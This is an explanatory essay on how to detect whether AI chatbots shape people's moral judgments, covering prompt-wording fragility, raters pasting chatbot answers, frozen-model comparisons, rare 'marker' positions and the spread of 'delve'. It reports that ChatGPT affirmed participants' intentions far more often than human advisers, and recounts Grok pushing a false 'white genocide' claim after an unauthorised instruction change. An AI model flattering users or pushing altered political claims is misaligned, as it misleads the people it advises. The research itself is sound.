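Even the names of the answer options can affect a model's moral judgments. In the Moral Machine experiment, a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups of people. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, ran 50,000 such scenarios through a small version of Meta's Llama 2. With the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model seemed to favour certain groups, such as the elderly and people of higher status. Renaming the options "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of these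 preferences, because the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer. Oh and Demberg also found that the earlier study whose method they were repeating had distributed the kinds of victims unevenly between the two labels, so a model that merely tended to pick one label would appear to have moral preferences.

Larger and newer models have related problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations. In all 23, the answer format affected the model's judgments in at least one way. For example, the order of the options had an effect in some cases, and some models strongly favoured the word "no" however the question was phrased. Huang also asked the models to rate each course of action on a scale and, separately, to state a decision in their own words, which another model classified.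 These two methods gave similar results, with a median correlation of 0.87. The models therefore seem to have fairly stable moral leanings on these dilemmas, but a single yes-or-no question is a poor way to measure them.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested how much wording affects models' verdicts on everyday conflicts, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Retelling a dilemma from a different point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Two structured ways of asking for a verdict produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. A rewritten prompt could easily produce a change as large as the 12-point rise in agreement that the developer saw in the earlier example.

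### When the people answering change

Language models match some groups of people better than others. Dillion and colleagues note that the models are probably most accurate about Western English speakers. They also note that GPT models tend to over-represent the views of liberal, well-paid and highly educated people, and that most models fail to capture the views of Americans who are over 65 or highly religious.

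Suppose raters under 40 give the same answer as the model on 80% of cases and older raters on 60%. If half the pool is under 40, average agreement is 70%. If older raters then drop out until four-fifths of the pool is under 40, average agreement rises to 76%, even though the remaining raters all answer as before.

The language of the questions can have a similar effect. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT and Claude with 1,675 Iranians who spoke Persian and English. The paper cites earlier research finding that people make more utilitarian choices in a foreign language. A survey that switched from Persian to English might therefore find people's answers closer to those of a utilitarian-leaning model, even if their moral views had not changed.

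Practice can also raise measured agreement by reducing raters' mistakes. Suppose the raters' settled views match the model on five cases in six in both 2022 and 2026. If they mistakenly give the opposite of their settled view 11% of the time in 2022 and 2% in 2026, measured agreement rises from 76% to 82%. An 11% error rate is plausible. Raters who made mistakes that often would change their answers to about a fifth of repeated cases, which is the top of the range that Keswani and colleagues found for decisions about kidney patients.

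### Answers pasted from a chatbot

A rater who pastes in a chatbot's answer raises the measured agreement between people and AI without changing anyone's mind. Researchers call this contamination. It is not AI influence as defined here, because the rater's own judgment may be unchanged, or the rater may not have formed one.

If individual raters match the model on 70% of cases when they answer for themselves, and a share *p* of all answers is pasted from the model, measured agreement is 70% plus *p* times the remaining 30%. Pasting alone would raise agreement to 82% if 40% of the answers were pasted.

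Estimates of how often crowd workers use AI in their submissions range from 0% to 84%. The newest estimate rests on the most direct evidence. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories and work records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and took part in studies on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. They matched 712,930 submissions, from December 2022 to February 2026, with ChatGPT conversations from the same time. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of submissions, and the share did not detectably rise over that period.

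Workers varied widely around that average. More than two-thirds had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 21 of the 408 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About 55% of assisted submissions involved subjective answers such as attitudes or evaluations, the category closest to moral judgment. About half involved multiple-choice answers, ratings or other fixed formats, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. Workers also risked little by using ChatGPT, since researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and visible instructions forbidding AI.

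The true rate could be higher than 1%, because three-quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose records Sehgal and colleagues didn't have. It could also be lower, because the study included only regular ChatGPT users, who probably paste more than other people do.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports much higher figures from a short survey about drones and privacy, run in the summer of 2025. Xu and Malkin looked for signs of AI use, such as copying the questions and pasting in long answers, and asked participants directly whether they had used AI. These checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for online piecework. The Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, so it is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses,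 which suggests that some of them were not independent people.

Other evidence suggests that some people use AI to answer surveys, though how many do so varies across surveys. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 9 of 155 people answering a survey about crowdsourcing admitted using AI to fill it in. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those from after 2022 than in earlier ones.

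At the rate Sehgal and colleagues found, pasting would raise agreement from 70% to only 70.3%. A pasting rate of 8% would raise it to 72.4%, and the Mechanical Turk rate would raise it to about 95%. So a developer can probably rule out pasting as the main explanation for a 12-point rise if its raters are well vetted, but not if it hires them through Mechanical Turk.

Majority verdicts complicate this, because a few pasted answers can reverse a close vote. If 101 raters would split 52 to 49 against the model's answer, the majority reverses when two of the 52 paste that answer instead of giving their own. In a small pool, the result may depend on whether it includes one or two of the heaviest users.

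### Old and new people, old and new models

A developer who has kept the 2022 model can compare its answers with the raters' 2026 answers. A *frozen model* is an archived version with no live search, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and instructions no longer change. Two sets of human answers and two models allow four comparisons instead of two.

In the example, the raters' majority agreed with the 2022 model on 70 cases in 2022 and with the 2026 model on 82 cases in 2026. Suppose the 2026 majority also agrees with the frozen 2022 model on 82. The frozen model's answers haven't changed, so the extra 12 must come from changes in the majority's answers, and tracking can't explain them. If the majority moved to the model's answer on 20 cases and away from it on 8, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time, assuming the cases are independent.

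Freezing the model also narrows the possible common causes. A court ruling in 2024 can't have affected a model whose training ended in 2022. The ruling could still push people towards an answer the model already gave, but that would be a coincidence, and a single ruling is unlikely to do so in many unrelated cases. A common cause would have to appear in the training text before the model was finished and reach most people afterwards, like an argument that philosophers published in 2020 and newspapers took up in 2025.

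The most serious alternative to AI influence as an explanation is that the old model had learned a view that was already spreading. Suppose that in 2022 most parents thought it acceptable to read a teenager's private messages, but the parents who wrote about it online were younger and mostly thought it wrong. The model learned the writers' answer. Over the next four years, their view reached other parents through friends, schools and magazine columns. By 2026 most parents agreed with the 2022 model, even if none of them had used it. Similarly, models favour some words that were already becoming more common. Surveys from before 2022 could show whether parents were already changing their minds.

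A frozen model also doesn't remove the problems on the human side. Agreement with the 2022 model would still rise if raters made fewer accidental errors or if the pool of raters were younger. It would also rise if raters in 2026 pasted in a chatbot's answers, wherever that chatbot still gives the same answer as the 2022 model.

If the 2026 majority instead agrees with the frozen model on only 70 cases, the net rise in agreement comes from the switch to the newer model. People may still have changed their judgments, as the table shows.

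| Whose answers changed | 2022 people, 2022 model | 2026 people, 2022 model | 2022 people, 2026 model | 2026 people, 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people's | 70 | 82 | 70 | 82 |
| Only the model's | 70 | 70 | 82 | 82 |
| Both | 70 | 70 | 62 | 82 |

In the bottom row, the majority changed its answer on 20 cases. It adopted the 2022 model's answer on 10 of these and abandoned an answer it had shared with that model on the other 10, so its agreement with the 2022 model stayed at 70. The 2026 model gives the majority's new answer on the 10 cases where the majority abandoned the shared answer. It also switched to the majority's answer on 2 cases where that answer hadn't changed, which brings its agreement with the majority to 82.

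Comparing the 2026 model with the raters' 2022 answers distinguishes the last two rows. A result of 82 would suggest that the developer built a model that fits the views raters already held in 2022. A result of 62 would mean that the new model fits the raters' new views much better than their old ones, so the raters' views and the model had changed together.

But we can't tell from the four numbers whether the raters or the model changed first. Perhaps the developer released a model in 2024 that gave the new answers and the raters adopted them in 2025, which would be AI influence. Or perhaps the raters changed their minds in 2023 and the developer trained the next model on their ratings, which would be tracking. Both would give 70, 70, 62 and 82. To distinguish them, the developer would need to have kept the intermediate versions and surveyed the raters between releases.

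None of the studies described above made all four comparisons. Nie and colleagues kept the people's answers fixed and varied the models. Schröder and colleagues collected new human ratings of older scenarios, but they slightly reworded the scenarios to fit a common format and tested mostly newer models. Pfeffer and colleagues call for research that follows the moral reasoning of models and people together over time, to help uncover influence in either direction.

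### What has to stay the same

The developer may not need to rerun the old model on the original 100 cases, because its saved answers from 2022 are enough. The weights are needed to ask a question that nobody asked in 2022, or to check whether an answer was a fluke. When GPT-4o splits 41.5% to 30.7% on the trolley problem, one saved "yes" is weak evidence of how the model usually answers.

Researchers outside the company have a harder time, since they often know a model only by its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a provider can put an updated version behind an unchanged name. It cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Researchers can also confuse versions in published work. Schröder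 and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo as the model that Dillion and colleagues had used, but the earlier paper names a different version, text-davinci-003. A model with openly published weights avoids this difficulty, because anyone can keep a copy.

The prompts also have to be identical, including the answer labels, background instructions and question order. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same list of items day after day. Each model's scores for past presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. One more day of news could hardly explain this, and the most likely cause was that the items appeared in a different order each day. The scores from Mistral's chatbot drifted by as much as a full point because the system behind it changed.

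Using an archived model rules out tracking only if the model has no live search. If the 2022 model can retrieve web pages in 2026, it takes in what people think that year, and its answers can follow their views even though its weights are the same.

The raters need to answer the same questions in the same form as in 2022. If a question has to change, for instance because it mentions an app that no longer exists, the developer can give both the old and new wordings to the frozen model, and give each wording to a separate, randomly chosen group of raters. Comparing the answers shows how much of any difference comes from the new wording.

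## Moral positions that models hold and people did not

When people's later answers match those of a frozen model, the only serious alternative to AI influence is that the model learned a view that was already spreading. This is less plausible if hardly anyone held the view at the time. Suppose parents often got advice from the developer's 2022 model that they may read a sixteen-year-old's messages, but only with another adult in the room. Almost no parent held that view in 2022. If a tenth of the developer's raters hold it in 2026, the model is an obvious possible source.

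A *model-specific position* is a moral answer or pattern that is common in a model's output but was rare among people before they encountered the model. Researchers can use such positions as markers to trace the model's influence on people.

### Shared errors

Editors of ancient texts used this kind of reasoning long before computers. Medieval scribes made mistakes when they copied books by hand, and later scribes copied those mistakes. If two manuscripts share the correct wording of a line, an editor learns little about whether one descends from the other, since both could have inherited it independently from the author's original. If both leave out the same line in the middle of an argument, they probably go back to one faulty copy. This inference only works if two scribes were unlikely to make the same mistake independently. A scribe can easily skip a line when two neighbouring lines end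 in the same word, so a shared omission of that kind is weaker evidence of a common source.

Mapmakers have used the same reasoning to set traps, drawing a street that doesn't exist and waiting for it to appear on a competitor's map. Telephone directory publishers did this too. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, the publisher Feist had 1,309 listings identical to those of a Kansas telephone company. Nearly all were for real subscribers, whom any complete directory of the area would include, but four were for people the company had made up, which only copying could explain.

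Geneticists make a similar argument from broken genes. Most mammals make their own vitamin C. Humans can't, because a gene for the last step no longer works, and monkeys and other apes carry the same gene with much of the same damage. Two species might have similar working genes because the genes do the same job, but that can't explain similar damage to a gene that does nothing. Guinea pigs can't make vitamin C either, but their gene broke separately and the damage is different. The details of the damage are therefore much better evidence of common descent than the inability itself.

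A moral position can serve as a marker if people would seldom have reached it without the model, even if the position is correct.

### How much a rare position should count

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation supports one explanation over another. Here it is the probability that a position would become more common if AI influenced people's views, divided by the probability that it would become equally common without that influence. Multiplying the odds someone gave AI influence before seeing the rise by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards.

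Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that its model has influenced the raters. It then sees a rise in one of two positions. The rare one is that a parent may read the messages only with another adult in the room. The popular one is that a parent shouldn't read them in secret. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| | Rare position | Popular position |
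|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rise with AI influence | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the rise without it | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood ratio | 30 | 1.2 |
| Odds of AI influence afterwards | 7.5 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Probability of AI influence afterwards | 88% | 23% |

If AI has influenced people, a rise in the popular position is more likely (0.60) than a rise in the rare one (0.30). A rise in the popular position is still poor evidence of AI influence, because it would probably have happened anyway.

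The result depends heavily on the 0.01, the chance that the rare position would have risen without the model. If that chance were 10%, the ratio would be 3 and the probability of AI influence would be 43% instead of 88%. Halving the 0.30 would lower the probability only to 79%. Anyone who proposes a marker therefore has to show, above all, that people would not have arrived at it by themselves.

### A tendency to say "no"

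The best-documented candidate for such a position comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). In its first experiment, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to the same 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their recommendation. Both patterns appeared again in a second experiment, with 474 more people and logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas.

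The third experiment used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and asked about both a behaviour and its opposite. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. It also reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time. The models did the same when that option required action, but when it only required carrying on as before, they chose it 99.25% of the time on average.

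Psychologists call the preference for doing nothing *omission bias*. People judge harm that someone causes by acting more harshly than equal harm that someone allows. Since people have this bias too, models that show an exaggerated form of it differ from people only in degree. The tendency to answer "no" is closer to being unique to models, because people barely showed it.

Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find where the two patterns came from. The chatbot version had both patterns. The version with pretraining alone had neither, nor did a version that researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. This matters for a marker because a model is most likely to pick up an already spreading view from pretraining text, and in this family of models the patterns came from somewhere else.

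Current models no longer share the tendency to answer "no". Huang measured this tendency on a scale from −1 (always pulled towards "no") to +1 (always pulled towards "yes"). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning switched off, mostly because of the word "no" itself and partly because of the option's position in the list. Switching reasoning on moved the score 0.70 towards zero. The later Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes". GPT-5.6 Luna looked neutral until Huang balanced the words, labels and order of the options, which showed that it tended to affirm whichever action the question proposed, with a score of +0.42. Someone who used one chatbot in 2024 and another in 2026 may have encountered opposite tendencies.

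Other 2026 work confirms that wording still affects models' verdicts, though not always in the same direction. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 versions, on 14 dilemmas, wording each as both "They should" do something and "They should not". Four small open models rejected the first statement 76% of the time and the second 77% of the time, so their "no" tendency barely depended on the wording. The commercial models were mostly steadier, but their agreement with one another still fell from 73% to 59% when the statement contained "not". However, forcing a model to agree or disagree exaggerates the problem. People who read a sample of the full answers found that the forced format had overcounted real endorsement by 38%.

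Omission bias has lasted too, but it varies widely between models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one version of a scenario, a friend will put an injured deer out of its misery only if the driver who hit it says so. In the other, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that recommends saying nothing in both versions lets the deer suffer in one and has it killed in the other. Eight models recommended inaction in both versions for 6% to 55% of scenarios, and five more, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, did so for 6% to 25%. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25%. Lee and colleagues had picked some scenarios on which different moral theories clash, and these produced more omission bias than the rest. The study didn't test any people, so its figures can't show whether current models have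 more omission bias than people do.

### What copying a "no" would look like

People who take a chatbot's advice copy its individual answers. They don't pick up a tendency to say "no", because that pattern only shows across many answers, which no single user sees. Suppose one father asks, "Is it wrong to read her messages?" and another asks, "Is it all right to read her messages?" A chatbot that leans towards "no" reassures the first and warns the second. The fathers leave with opposite views about the same act, and neither becomes more inclined to say "no" in general.

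Suppose half of parents ask a chatbot whether reading the messages is wrong, and the other half ask whether it is acceptable. In each group, half already think it is acceptable. If the chatbot answers "no" 70% of the time to both questions, 70% of the first group hear that reading is acceptable, compared with 30% of the second. If one parent in five adopts whatever the chatbot says, 54% of the first group and 46% of the second end up thinking it acceptable. The average for all parents is still 50%, so a survey would miss the chatbot's influence unless it recorded how each parent worded the question, which would reveal the 8-point gap between the groups.

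Even then, the gap could exist because the two groups differed before they asked. A father who feels guilty may be more likely to ask whether it is wrong. A researcher would also need to know the fathers' earlier views, or would have to assign the wording at random.

### Harm, generosity and existing policies

Other candidates are positions that a person could adopt directly. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models a nine-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian views. Some items concern harming people for a greater good, such as whether innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if that saves more lives. Others concern impartial generosity, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when a charity could use it well. Each model rated its agreement with each item from 1 to 7, ten times under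 each of six sets of instructions, some of which reversed the scale.

On harm, a sample of 282 ordinary people averaged 3.31, while GPT-4 averaged 2.04 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1.53. Most other models also scored lower than people, which indicates a firmer rejection of harm. On generosity, people averaged 3.65. Some small models scored far higher, such as Google's Gemma 7B at 6.14, but GPT-4 scored 3.64, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored a little below people. The extremely generous scores therefore came mainly from models that few people consult for advice.

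The rejection of harm was more widespread among the models, but it is too common among people to be good evidence of AI influence. People's scores had a standard deviation of 1.22, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, about 15% of people rejected harm as firmly as GPT-4 did. A view that one person in seven already holds can easily spread without a chatbot's help. OpenAI's o1-mini also doesn't fit the pattern well, since it often approved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. The 15 models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may differ.

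In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave 52 models thousands of self-driving-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment and calculated how much each feature of a person changed the chance that the model would spare them. People slightly favour the physically fit (0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1). The GPT-4 models slightly favoured the less fit (−0.1), Gemini models favoured them more strongly (−0.3), and three Claude models more strongly still (about −0.5). People have hardly any preference between pedestrians and passengers (0.1), but Gemini 1.5 Pro strongly favoured pedestrians (0.7) and Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers (−0.4).

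These positions are too unstable to be good markers. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from −0.7 to 0.7 on pedestrians in a single update. Ahmad and Takemoto also used the "Case 1" and "Case 2" labels that Oh and Demberg found unreliable, and they tested models only up to 2024. Few people ever ask a chatbot whom a car should run over, so few can have learned a preference about it from one.

Chatbots' leaning towards existing policies is more recent and affects questions that people do ask. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo. They wrote 24 policy dilemmas, such as whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce emissions savings. They posed each dilemma with every trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a proposal for a new policy and once as a question about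 keeping an existing one. Six chatbots recommended the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Two newer models from 2026 also favoured existing policies. The choice of chatbot explained only 6.2% of the variation, so users of different chatbots would have met much the same leaning.

People also tend to want stronger reasons for a change than for carrying on, and psychologists have studied this since at least the 1980s. The marker of AI influence would therefore have to be the size of the leaning, and measuring that means giving people the same 24 dilemmas. The models' leaning also isn't general, as the Waterloo researchers found no clear sign of it in chatbots' advice about recipes or home heating.

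### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, abruptly began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics, such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company soon removed the change.

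Influence is hard to trace in such an episode, even though neither public opinion nor the training text can have caused a change that someone typed into the instructions. Musk and many others had been making the same claim for years, and what was new was a chatbot raising it unprompted. Two days before the malfunction, the first white South Africans had arrived in the United States under a new refugee programme, and a week after it President Trump confronted South Africa's president with the claim in front of cameras. If more Americans believed it by June, Grok would be only one of several possible reasons, and probably a minor one after so short a time. Newspapers also reported the malfunction widely, mostly while explaining that the claim is false, so the episode may have led some people to doubt it. Current versions of Grok don't have the alteration, and the claim is mainly about facts,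 although people draw moral conclusions from it.

### What people hear when they ask for advice

A model may express an unusual moral position when a researcher questions it but never pass that position on to users. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all three researchers behind the 2025 study of the "no" tendency, show how this can happen in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They told participants that they might win £97 in a lottery and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants first discussed the decision with a version of ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

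When the researchers asked the model directly to make the decision, it gave the whole £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts, which would be very unusual for a person. In conversations with participants, it named an amount 64% of the time, and those amounts averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model moved towards people's views by accommodating whoever it was talking to. It affirmed what the participant intended in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

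Participants who had talked to the model planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those with a human adviser and £30.40 for those with no adviser. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and if anything the model's group planned to give less, so there is no sign that the model's generosity influenced them. But this is weak evidence that people resist a model's unusual positions, because the participants hardly encountered this one. A researcher looking for markers should therefore take them from real conversations, not from questionnaires that models fill in alone.

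Researchers can also introduce an uncommon position themselves. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people in Russia judged 18 dilemmas. Before judging 12 of these, some participants heard an answer that contradicted the usual answer of a separate control group. It came either from six actors on a video call or from a synthetic voice that participants believed was an AI system. On an index where a lower score means more conformity, the group that heard the actors scored 1.12. The group that heard the voice give a sentence or two of reasons came close, at 1.23, and the group that heard it give answers without reasons scored 1.56.

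So people will go along with an unusual moral answer from what they take to be an AI, especially if it comes with a reason. But the voice was a recording that a member of the team switched on, and participants responded moments after hearing it, so they may not have kept the view. The lasting shifts in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* came from a real chatbot, which made participants stricter or more lenient depending on its instructions. A general trend in moral opinion could not easily produce shifts in both directions.

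In both experiments, the researchers chose the direction. None of the studies described here traced a position from a model's ordinary advice to the moral judgments of the people who received it, as other studies have tried to do for words such as "delve".

### How a marker can mislead

A position can be rare among the public but common among the people who trained the model. Suppose 2% of parents think another adult should be in the room, but 30% of the developer's staff and raters do, perhaps because many of them once worked in schools with such a rule. The model learns the rule from them, but their friends and neighbours may too, in which case the rule spreads without the model. The developer could check for this by asking its staff and raters for their views before training. This problem is less serious for the "no" tendency. Maier told Dolan that it came from fine-tuning models on what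 companies and users considered good behaviour, but ordinary people who answered the same questions barely had it.

A view that few people hold may also be one that is becoming more common. In 2022, many cooks would have found it odd if a model had said it was wrong to boil a lobster alive. But biologists had been collecting evidence that lobsters feel pain, and a British law recognised them as sentient that year. If far more people condemn the practice in 2030, they will have had plenty of reasons besides a chatbot's opinion. The share of people who held a view in 2022 therefore matters less than whether that share was already growing.

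People can also reach the same position as a model independently, by the same argument, just as guinea pigs and apes separately lost the ability to make vitamin C. Someone who accepts that pain is bad and that lobsters feel it can conclude without a chatbot that hurting lobsters is bad. This is a reason to prefer arbitrary details, like the other adult in the room, as markers of AI influence over principles that any thoughtful person might work out. But an arbitrary detail is also less likely to convince anyone. If the chance that it spreads under AI influence falls from 0.30 to 0.02, while the chance without influence stays at 0.01, the likelihood ratio drops from 30 to 2. The most useful markers would be arbitrary in some detail but sensible enough for people to repeat.

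Choosing the marker after looking at people's answers can greatly inflate the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher compares people and models on 100 unusual positions, each with a 1% chance of rising among people for reasons unrelated to AI. If the positions move independently, the chance that at least one rises is 63%. Even if AI influence made such a rise certain, the likelihood ratio for "at least one of the 100 rose" would be only about 1.6. A researcher who reports only the one that rose will claim a ratio many times larger. To avoid this, researchers should record the marker and the direction they expect people to move before collecting the later answers.

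A marker can also lose its value by spreading. In the 1930s, an American map company put an invented place called Agloe at a road junction in New York State. As the story is usually told, the company later found Agloe on a rival's map and accused the rival of copying, but the rival replied that Agloe existed. Somebody had seen the name on the first company's map and opened the Agloe General Store there.

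Moral markers have the same weakness. Once enough parents insist on another adult in the room and write about it online, the next model will learn the rule from them. That model could then agree with the public because it tracked the public's views. A frozen copy of the older model avoids this problem because it can't learn from what people write later. Publishing the marker creates another problem, since raters may read about it and developers may train it out of their models. Anyone who plans to use a marker for several years has reason to keep it private.

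Finding no trace of a marker is only weak evidence against AI influence. In the example with the rare position, the chance of seeing no rise was 70% with AI influence and 99% without it, so seeing no rise would lower the probability of influence only from 20% to about 15%. The marker might have been too odd to catch on, even if people adopted more ordinary views from AI. Most of what chatbots tell parents about a teenager's privacy is what many parents already think, and a father who got such a view from a chatbot can't be distinguished from one who got it from his sister.

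## Changes that begin when a model is released

The content of an ordinary moral view gives no clue that it came from a chatbot, but the date when people began to adopt it might. Suppose parents' views on reading a teenager's messages change slowly for years, then much faster from the month when a developer releases a new model. The model would then be a plausible cause. If the faster change began a year before the release, something else must have started it.

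### When the model changes first

A cause comes before its effect, but the side that changed first did not necessarily cause the other to change. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it, because the drop in air pressure that brings the storm reaches the barometer before the rain arrives.

A common cause can likewise affect a model before any survey records its effect on people. Suppose a court rules in January 2025 that teenagers have a right to private correspondence. Parents hear about it on the news, and by March many have changed their minds. The ruling also leads the developer's staff to revise their principles, and they release a new model in May. The next survey of parents is in November, so the model appears to change six months before the parents, although the parents changed first.

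A more elaborate analysis of the same dates doesn't help. Economists often use the Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series help to predict another. If court rulings kept affecting the model's answers before they affected parents' survey answers, the model's answers would help to predict the parents' answers and pass the test, even if the model hadn't influenced any parents.

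A sharp change in a trend is better evidence that AI changed people's minds if it starts on a date set for unrelated reasons. Suppose that in a monthly survey, the share of parents who think reading the messages is wrong rises by 0.2 percentage points a month during 2022, reaching 42% in November. A developer then releases a model. At the earlier rate, the share would be 44.4% a year later, but it is 48%. The earlier trend accounts for 2.4 points of the 6-point rise. The other 3.6 points are due to the model or to anything else that began at about the same time.

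It matters why a developer chose a release date. A developer might release a tool for parents when parents have suddenly become worried about phones, and that worry could explain both the release and the break in the trend. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had no reason to time the release to changes in how academics talk. Nobody was surveying moral judgments every month at the time, but people were recording talks and podcasts, so researchers could later count the words in them.

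### "Delve" in talks and podcasts

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, tested whether people began to speak more like ChatGPT after its release. The July 2025 revision covers 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes, about 740,000 hours of speech. The researchers transcribed the recordings themselves because YouTube's own transcripts showed a sudden rise in the word "um" from about May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to software that wrote down each "um" rather than because speakers had changed.

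To find the words ChatGPT prefers, the researchers asked several OpenAI models to polish, improve or clarify thousands of texts by human writers. They then compared how many documents contained each word before and after editing. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" were more than 300 times as high after editing as before. With the later GPT-4o, they were about 40 times as high. Each word's score is the logarithm of this odds ratio, combined across models, prompts and sources of abstracts. A score of zero means that ChatGPT uses the word about as often as people do.

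High-scoring words can serve as markers of the model's influence, much like a shared copying error. But people said "delve" before ChatGPT too, so Yakura and colleagues also had to estimate how often they would have said it if ChatGPT had never come out. They used a *synthetic control*, a comparison series built from cases that the event should not have affected. It works in three steps:

1. Choose the "donors". Yakura and colleagues took the tenth of all words with scores closest to zero, and from these kept the 100 closest in meaning to "delve".
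2. Find the weighted average of the donors that best follows the use of "delve" in the years before the release. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
3. Apply the same weights after the release. The gap between this average and the real use of "delve" is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

In an invented example, suppose that a mixture of 70% "sift" and 30% "ponder" had closely matched the frequency of "delve" for four years. If the mixture predicts that 1.3% of talks in a given month of 2024 will contain "delve", and 2% do, the estimated effect is 0.7 percentage points.

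The real gap could still be a fluke, since the match between any word and its control eventually gets worse. Yakura and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure for every donor, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. For each word, they divided the average squared gap after the release by the average squared gap before it. The result for "delve" in academic talks was p = 0.010, about the lowest value possible with 100 donors. The match worsened more for "delve" than for practically any of the words ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. The rise also appeared when they used randomly chosen words or synonyms of "delve" as donors.

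They also repeated the analysis with false release dates, one every three months over the two years before the real one. The ratio was highest at the real date in the main analysis, but not in the analysis with random donors. This makes an earlier start unlikely, but a later one remains possible because they tried no dates after the release. If "delve" had taken off in April 2023, the ratio would still have tended to rise as the false date moved closer to that month, and it would have been highest at the real release date, the latest one they tried.

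Other words that ChatGPT uses especially often, including "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous", also became more common in the talks. Many of the 20 highest-scoring words grew by about 25–50% a year relative to their controls. Some did not change, and none became significantly rarer.

Academics may read from a script, so Yakura and colleagues used podcasts to test spontaneous speech, keeping only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. The rise in "delve" relative to its synthetic control was significant for three of the five podcast topics. The p-value was 0.03 for podcasts about science and technology, and 0.04 for both business and education. The rise was not significant for sports (p = 0.66) or for religion and spirituality (p = 0.29).

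One would expect that pattern if people in science, business and education encounter more of ChatGPT's writing. But it is weaker evidence than the result for talks. A strict correction for testing five topics would require p-values below 0.01, and none of the five is that low. Finding a significant result for business but not for religion also does not show that the two topics differ.

### Unscripted speech before and after 2022

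In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) asked the same question and reached a more cautious conclusion. They collected 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Each podcast contributed the same number of episodes from before 2022 (mostly 2019 to 2021) as from 2023 to 2025.

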